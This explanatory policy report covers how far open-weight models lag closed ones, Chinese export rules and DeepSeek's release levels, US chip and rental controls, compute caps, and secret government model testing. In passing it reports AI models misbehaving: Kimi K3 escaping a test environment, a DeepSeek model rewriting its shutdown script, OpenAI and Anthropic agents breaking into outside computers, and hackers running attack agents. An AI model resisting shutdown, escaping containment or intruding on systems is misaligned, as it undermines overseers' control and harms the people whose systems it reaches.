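Estimates of the lag differ partly because researchers measure it on different days. Raschka measures it on the day an open model comes out, when it is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch calculates the lag for every day in the period and takes the average, which includes these waits between releases. People planning defences can use Raschka's method to estimate the earliest date an open model might match a closed one, and Epoch's to estimate the usual lag.

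The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. Under this generous rule, the average lag is four months. It would be six months if Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

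The choice of tests matters even more. Raschka wants to compare models from different years, so he uses an old version of an index that the company Artificial Analysis keeps changing. On that version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, which puts the open model at 92% of the closed model's score. On the current index, according to Tom's Hardware, they score 47 and 65, or 72%. The scales are not strictly comparable, but the current index includes newer tests on which Chinese models do worse. Haselhorst also got noticeably different lags when he used Epoch's index instead of Artificial Analysis's.

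Benchmarks probably overstate how capable open models are compared with closed ones. Epoch reports evidence that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also says that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. Its publisher signed the July letter, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. Epoch also leaves out models that companies have not released, which makes the best closed models look less advanced than they are.

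A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. When closed models improve suddenly, an open model only a few months behind can still lack the ability that worries people.

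The nine-month figure is a projection. Starting from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months, Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine if restrictions on distillation slow Chinese developers further. Tighter chip rules and the limits China has put on its own companies since October may also widen the gap, but Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, shows no sign of that yet.

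### How long the Mythos restriction lasted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. By this measure, the restriction kept the capability from the public for about four months, less time than Anthropic had expected in June.

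Other tests suggest that defenders had more time. Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar set. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so the test on which an open model does best may be the most relevant for defenders.

A prudent plan would assume a lag of about four months in cybersecurity and treat anything beyond that as luck. That is enough time for a well-staffed company to repair its most serious flaws, but not for volunteers with thousands of reports to work through. None of these estimates covers biology, where Amodei expects defenders to need the most time.

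## China's move towards conditional release

Companies in China mostly determine how long an American restriction on a closed model stays effective. By December 2025 their open-weight models seemed to have caught up with or even overtaken rivals elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). In the second half of 2026 some of these companies began to hold back weights or remove dangerous skills before release, and the Chinese government proposed controls on what they could send abroad.

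### Openness and control in one speech

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who concluded that China would keep publishing weights whatever the risk. He points out that Xi also called for "security and controllability", and ended by urging better measures against loss of control. A 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster thinks the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

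Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already monitors online platforms closely and the best models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might change them. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, similarly told Shen (2026) that China might find open models too dangerous to release once they approached Claude Mythos. By some measures, GLM-5.3 approached Mythos a month later.

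### A draft export ban

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, and invited comments for a month. On 17 November the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson still described the proposal as a draft, so developers were planning around rules that were not yet final.

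The ministries would ban 14 exports and require licences for 26. The Commerce Ministry's explanation in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) lists AI that writes and mutates malicious code among the bans. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence. The ministry fears that attackers could use the banned tools against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

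Many other leading models would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that meeting any one of these conditions would be enough:

- The developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train the model. Chinese models released by 20 October had used at most about a fifth of that.
- The model has at least 2 trillion weights. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, were that large.
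- The model ranks in the world's top ten for overall performance, a particular skill, amount of use, safety, training efficiency or some similar measure.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models trained on "important data". ChinaTalk's version seems more likely, because KSL also reports the ban on sensitive data and the size limit separately. Either way, these conditions are poor measures of danger, since a harmless model could need a licence because it is popular.

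The draft is more favourable to open weights than talk of a ban suggests. Developers who publish a restricted technology as open source would automatically get a licence almost as soon as they filed for one, and technology that is already public would not need one. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs. The Chinese ministries want to control the transfer of the model itself, such as when a company installs it on a customer's servers abroad. In June the US Commerce Department had taken nearly the opposite position when it treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export.

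Automatic licences would not cover a banned technology. Officials might apply the ban to a general-purpose model that can write malicious code, even if nobody designed it to do so. That possibility alone gave developers a reason to remove a model's hacking skills before publishing it.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Six days later, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration did not stop publication, but it lets officials see what companies plan to release while they decide how strict to make the final rules.

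### What the developers held back

Alibaba made the clearest break from open release. Its Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, but it launched the latest flagship version without releasing the weights.

Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson report that the recent Chinese models are also better at defensive work, but they cite no tests of how much offensive ability is left, and K3.1 Pro's high general scores do not show this. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called the removal of offensive material from training "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not a complete solution. The earlier experiments with filtered biological data support his caution, since further training on the missing material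 can restore much of what filtering removed.

Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. The review can't have been a response to the October draft, although officials may have spoken to the company privately. The outside tests showed that the review left the model's abilities largely intact. People who received a warning and repaired their systems in time benefited most.

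### Two hundred targets in eleven days

The day after the ministries published their draft, a hacking group that the American security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China began using AI agents. Over 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The agents worked through an attack program called ARTEX and mostly used a DeepSeek model, while a human operator instructed them in Chinese.

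CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. The company told CyberScoop that the group had broken into about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but that figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence.

The agents used familiar techniques. They got into one Greek government body with keys that were in a 2022 file and that the organisation had probably never changed. AI mainly added speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's view that this lets one operator attack more targets at once than manual work would allow.

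The contribution of open weights is less clear. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX can apparently also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said in August that Chinese hackers liked DeepSeek for its low cost and weak safeguards. It also said it had recorded no incidents involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for them to run (NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran its own copy of the DeepSeek model. If it used DeepSeek's hosted service, withholding the weights would have made no difference.

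An export ban would be a weak defence against such a group, because hackers working inside China can get a Chinese model without anyone exporting it.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. A year earlier it had released its V3.2 model without publishing any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called this "extremely irresponsible" if the company really had skipped the tests. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) takes that remark from Russian retellings, so the exact wording is uncertain.

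ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure.

1. DeepSeek assesses a new model in four areas: cyber attack, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control.
2. In each area it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with leading closed models.
3. The comparison places the model on one of three levels in that area. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore still reach the top level for cyber attack.
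4. DeepSeek then decides separately whether to offer the model on its own servers and whether to publish the weights. Approval for hosted access does not carry over to the weights.

The conditions for publishing weights get stricter with each level, as both ChinaTechNews and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describe.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
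|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | A red-line analysis that documents a safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

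A red line is a threshold of intolerable risk. DeepSeek refers to the red lines in a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the first version of that framework to existing models. If DeepSeek cannot show a safety margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It could still sell hosted access to the original model. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had not closed any particular model under the policy by 4 December.

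The tests without guardrails, meaning the filters on DeepSeek's servers, are a real improvement. In a Concordia AI evaluation about a week before the policy appeared, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters on and 40% with them off. But switching off filters is a much milder test than the malicious retraining OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

DeepSeek's levels can also change even when the danger doesn't. Suppose a new model and the best closed model both score 60 for cyber attack, while the best open model scores 45. The new model is at L3. If a closed competitor then reaches 80, the new model drops to L2, although it is as dangerous as before and the public still can't download anything comparable. Both levels require a red-line analysis, but only L3 requires the documented safety margin. Because open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones,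 L3 may seldom apply. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, would probably have been L1 or L2 for cyber attack.

DeepSeek sets no numerical limits. Its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). The company does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margins. The people who test models must be independent of those who manage releases, and the ethics committee has at least seven members, but no outsider can overrule the company.

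DeepSeek's record is a reason for caution. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test for severe threats and be open about their models' abilities and limits. DigiTimes later relayed a report that DeepSeek had evaluated such risks without disclosing the details. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. The new policy requires DeepSeek to describe the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing in each model's documentation, so outsiders will be able to check whether it does.

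### Safety, state control or profit

The developers had good reasons to worry about safety. Hackers were using their models, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the AI Security Institute. Tencent and Moonshot gave up abilities that some customers would have paid for, which is hard to explain by profit. But they may have done it to please Beijing, since their November releases came only a few weeks after the draft.

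The draft looks more like an attempt to control valuable technology than a safety measure. It also covers chip designs, gene therapies and solar panels, and a model's popularity is a poor measure of what an attacker could do with it. ChinaTalk cites a 2020 speech in which Xi treated the protection of intellectual property as a matter of national security, so Chinese officials may not separate the two aims. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber abilities as strategic assets. Automatic licences for open-source releases are evidence against the technology-control explanation, at least for now, because a government that wanted to keep its best models at home would not let companies publish them after filing a form.

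Withholding weights can also be profitable. DeepSeek's permissive licence lets any cloud company sell access to its models without involving DeepSeek. Inc. Russia notes that withholding the weights of its best models would make business customers more dependent on DeepSeek's own service, though they could switch to other suppliers' open models. But a developer short of chips may struggle to meet all the demand for hosted access, and Webster gives this as one reason Chinese start-ups publish weights. Alibaba's closed Qwen fits all three explanations, so it is weak evidence for any of them.

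Later decisions will give better evidence of whether safety, state control or profit is the main reason. If it is safety, developers should withhold the models that score highest on tests of dangerous capabilities, whatever their size, and keep publishing harmless ones, even those that would have sold well. State control would look more likely if officials refused licences for large but harmless models, or if Chinese customers could download weights that foreigners could not. Profit would be the better explanation if a company kept a low-risk model closed until its successor was on sale and then published the older model, or if DeepSeek withheld a model's weights, citing the hacking risk, but sold hosted access to it with safeguards as weak as those that attract hackers now.

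## Computing power: licences and caps against public provision

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments can control compute more easily than data or model weights, which anyone can copy once they are published. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, owners can keep other people from using them, inspectors can count the chips, and very few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits.

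These advantages shrink as clusters get smaller. A site with 100,000 chips needs about as much electricity as a small city. But a standard server holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison, so sixteen chips fit in one cabinet.

### Who has the chips

Companies own most of this hardware. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About 75% of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. These shares are rough because the data cover perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing.

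The largest system in the data was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. In March 2025 it had 200,000 chips, and its hardware was worth about $7 billion in total. The performance of leading systems had been doubling every nine months, so Colossus in March 2025 is a conservative benchmark for the private data centres of late 2026.

University researchers work on a smaller scale. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 of them at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at 3 or less out of 5, and only about 10% could use H100s. The survey was small and is now two years old. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues also showed that good engineering can make up for some missing hardware. They trained a model with a billion weights on four chips in 18 days, while its original developers had used 64 chips for three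 days. Kimi K3, however, has 2,800 times as many weights.

### Asking cloud customers who they are

People who cannot buy chips can rent them from a cloud company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. The department had still not finalised the proposal a year later, when President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

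Identity checks are a small burden on honest customers, who can use the chips as before once they have proved their identity. But a determined customer can rent through a company registered elsewhere. The provider also can't learn what the chips are computing from a check that only identifies who is paying for them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration attempted much broader controls in its last week. Its AI Diffusion Rule of 13 January 2025 required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to the rationing systems of the First World War. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy the chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Other countries, such as India, Israel and Poland, each got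 a quota of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, a quarter as many chips as Colossus has.

A company from one of the middle countries could get a separate allowance, more than six times its country's quota, if it met American security requirements. Small orders were exempt. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million total processing performance (TPP) per buyer per year. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the exemption let each buyer get about 1,700 of them a year.

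In May 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office found that this announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Holland & Knight, 2026). For eighteen months, the United States neither enforced nor repealed its worldwide chip quotas.

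The Diffusion Rule was partly meant to limit China's use of data centres abroad (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). Without it, Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could apparently still rent them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Forbes Ukraine's *Китайські Alibaba та ByteDance тренують ШІ-моделі за кордоном, щоб отримати чипи Nvidia*. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review.

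### Closing the rental route

BIS released an interim rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how the rule works.

1. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. The same applies to companies from Macau and the embargoed countries, and to their foreign subsidiaries.
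2. The limit covers all the chips in a group of linked data centres, and a customer cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary.
3. The supplier has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.
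4. The rule follows chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, it needs American permission, even if it bought the chips years ago.

The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The limit determines only when companies must apply for a licence, because BIS will decide applications case by case.

A rented cluster of 750 H100s, running at half its top speed, could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year. The largest Chinese models up to October had needed around 2 × 10^25, or twenty months on such a cluster. A company could rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. This would help little with a single training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work much better for answering customers' requests. The rule therefore restricts training large models far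 more than using them.

BIS (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this unusual remark as a sign of disagreement within the government. American policy on selling chips was also inconsistent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to buyers in China, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of the main model. Even so, the government needs a good explanation for approving 150,000 chips for Tencent when it considers 750 rented chips a security risk.

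Such discretion also invites suspicion about who benefits. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. An investigation doesn't show that they did. Published criteria for granting licences would make such influence easier to detect.

### The first claimed effects in China

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported delays at two Chinese developers, in a story The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027.

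Very little of this can be an effect of the rule so far. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Reuters' source blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said only that the rule could push the release into 2027. Tom's Hardware goes further and attributes the delay to a shortage of chips. Moonshot's estimate assumes that it loses all its overseas computing. The sources were anonymous, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

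Reports of specific transactions are stronger evidence because they can be checked. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips at an Indonesian data centre. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and data centres in the region had spare capacity. Moonshot has also been looking for chips to rent in Europe, where the same limit applies.

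How much the rule hurts a developer depends on where it trains its models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. DeepSeek trains in China, on Nvidia chips it bought before the bans, and is working with Huawei on replacements. This is a problem if the rule is meant to prevent cyber attacks, because it puts more pressure on Moonshot, which reduced its latest model's hacking ability, than on DeepSeek, whose model Vapor Panda used. The rule also does nothing about hackers who run existing models.

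Huawei's chips may eventually make the controls much less effective. But in August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on them, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Nvidia's Rubin performs 25 times as many operations per second as Huawei's next chip when running a model, according to Tom's Hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects China to fall further behind at first, but thinks the switch to Chinese chips could leave its industry less exposed to American restrictions later. If he is right, the controls give the United States more time now but reduce its influence over Chinese developers later.

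### A limit of sixteen chips

The strictest detailed proposal would bind American companies too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, expects that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to postpone it, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that used inspectors, export controls and sanctions to enforce the treaty. If those failed, members could take other steps to disrupt a forbidden project.

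The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a ban on using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Nobody outside a monitored site could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal capacity, in one cluster. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the American limits come to far larger sums.

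| Limit | Approximate number of H100s | Approximate purchase cost |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty: chips in one place without monitoring | 16 | $500,000 |
| November 2026 rule: chips rented to a Chinese company without a licence | 750 | $23 million |
| AI Diffusion Rule: exempt small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | $53 million |

The treaty would stop every leading developer from training a new general model. It would also stop much smaller projects, including any the size of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, which both used four or five times the permitted maximum of computing power. Universities and cloud companies with more than two full servers would have to accept monitoring. The treaty would not affect someone with a gaming computer, a hospital with one server or the makers of self-driving cars. People could also keep using existing models, so the treaty would do nothing about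 harm from those already in circulation, such as GLM-5.3.

With today's methods, sixteen chips working at half speed would need two weeks to reach the amount of computing that requires approval, four years to reach the amount that is banned, and almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. Scher and colleagues argue against a limit several times higher on the grounds that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, the same sixteen chips could match the largest models of 2025 in about 12 days.

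They therefore want to ban research into more efficient training as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would verify the ban through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, because an idea that a researcher keeps secret is harder to detect than a warehouse full of servers.

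Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such powers. They answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. This is a strong argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would see a council of two governments gaining authority over a whole field of science to prevent something that may not be imminent. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

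### Do thresholds spare ordinary users?

MIRI's limit would at first affect only giant companies, as supporters of compute limits often say. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so sixteen of them equal 48 to 160 such machines. But if the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then in about three and a half to five years one home computer could do what those sixteen chips do now. At that rate, BIS would likewise have to cut the November 2026 limit from 750 H100s to 250 after one year, 28 after three and 9 after four to keep the same capability out of reach.

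Governments would then have to extend the limits to household equipment, let the capability spread, or stop the research that makes training cheaper. Scher and colleagues reject limits on household equipment as morally undesirable and choose to stop the research. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thinks 10^20 operations might be enough for superintelligence, which one H100 can perform in 27 hours. The commenter also thinks nobody could enforce a limit that low.

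The limits would affect some modest users immediately. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need twenty of them just to load Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. Under MIRI's treaty, the company would have to load the model at a monitored site unless it bought chips with more memory.

The November rule also affects some small buyers. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and it abolishes the exemption for small orders. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers. A Brazilian university that wants a single H100 server poses very little danger, but it will generally need American permission. An American company's office in the same city only has to be named in a monthly report.

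### Publicly funded computing

A different policy is to give people outside the companies more computing power without restricting the companies' own chips. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to do this for American researchers. A federal task force proposed in January 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later, partly with donations. Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of technology and support, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

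Even NAIRR's full budget, which had to cover data, software and staff as well as chips, was less than half of what the hardware in Colossus cost, so NAIRR was never going to let professors compete with xAI. But a few weeks on several hundred chips would let someone who has four run experiments they couldn't run before.

California's version, CalCompute, is at an earlier stage. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a group of experts to design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027. The provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the law does not commit the state to building anything.

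Europe's JUPITER supercomputer opened in Germany in 2025 at a cost of about €500 million. Climate scientists, physicists and others share its roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, 12% of the number Colossus had in March 2025. The European Union also plans up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, half the Colossus figure.

Public projects also fall behind while governments plan them. If the best private systems keep doubling in performance every nine months, they will be six times as powerful by the time a government has spent two years choosing a site and buying equipment. A public programme will probably fail if it aims to match the frontier, but it has a much better chance of supporting independent research, because researchers can learn a great deal from models well below the frontier.

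Apertus is the best example so far. Its Swiss developers trained the first version on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The larger model had 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this took about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times what MIRI's treaty would allow. A strict cap would therefore outlaw one of the few fully open large models. BLOOM, which volunteers trained on a French public supercomputer, took about 4 × 10^23 operations and would have needed approval.

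### The same suppliers

Supporters of public computing often present it as a check on the power of large companies. It does make researchers less dependent on cloud companies, since they no longer need to accept Amazon's or Microsoft's prices and terms. NAIRR reduces that dependence less, because Microsoft donated some of its computing and could decline to renew the donation.

Public computing does not reduce dependence on the chipmakers. Alps and JUPITER run on Nvidia's chips, so European governments that want independence from American companies are still buying from one. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, uses chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, but AMD is also American and, like Nvidia, relies on TSMC to make its best chips.

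Washington has power over these machines as well. It could refuse to license the next order or, as it did in the November rule, attach new conditions to chips that have been running abroad for years. That rule doesn't affect European public supercomputers as long as they don't rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, but a later rule could be broader. A government that wants to keep its researchers working through a dispute with the United States would need chips that American law does not reach, and Huawei is currently their main supplier.

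Independent researchers need model weights as well as chips. With enough time on JUPITER, they could run Kimi K3, alter it and look for dangerous abilities, but they could do the same with Claude Mythos 5.2 only if Anthropic gave them the weights.

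## Oversight behind closed doors

The public has to rely on the companies that hold closed models, and on whichever officials and evaluators those companies let in, to learn what is wrong with the models. In August 2026 the US government finished the rules for a programme to test such models and kept the rules secret. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

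### The government looks first

The programme follows from the executive order of 2 June, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The programme has four steps.

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber attack and defence, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is above the threshold. If it is, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
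3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else outside the company.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their security.

The programme is voluntary and excludes open-weight models. Its threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon and still not count as a covered frontier model. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* argues that, judging by what has leaked, the framework misses many core AI safety concerns.

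Another weakness is that the government gets access shortly before a release, when the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and a check that starts 30 days before release can easily miss such an incident.

A White House official said on 3 August that the White House had met the deadline for its AI framework, but would not reveal its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

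Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publicly release its AI model evaluation framework "baffling". He objected to governing so important a technology by rules that are both secret and voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The combination is worse than either part alone, because a court could at least examine secret rules if they were binding and a company challenged a decision, while customers and journalists could see which companies ignored voluntary rules if those rules were public.

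### The testing centre goes quiet

Before the order, the government tested models more openly. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. When it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI said that developers often gave it versions with fewer safeguards or none. It could also share findings with the public and other researchers.

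A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented it (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in Hindustan Times). CAISI kept testing models internally. The halt was apparently incomplete, since CAISI's estimate of how far the Chinese model GLM-5.3 lagged in cyber skills became public after the model's release in August. But a report on a foreign competitor's open model does little to help Americans judge the closed models they use.

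By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent leader, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

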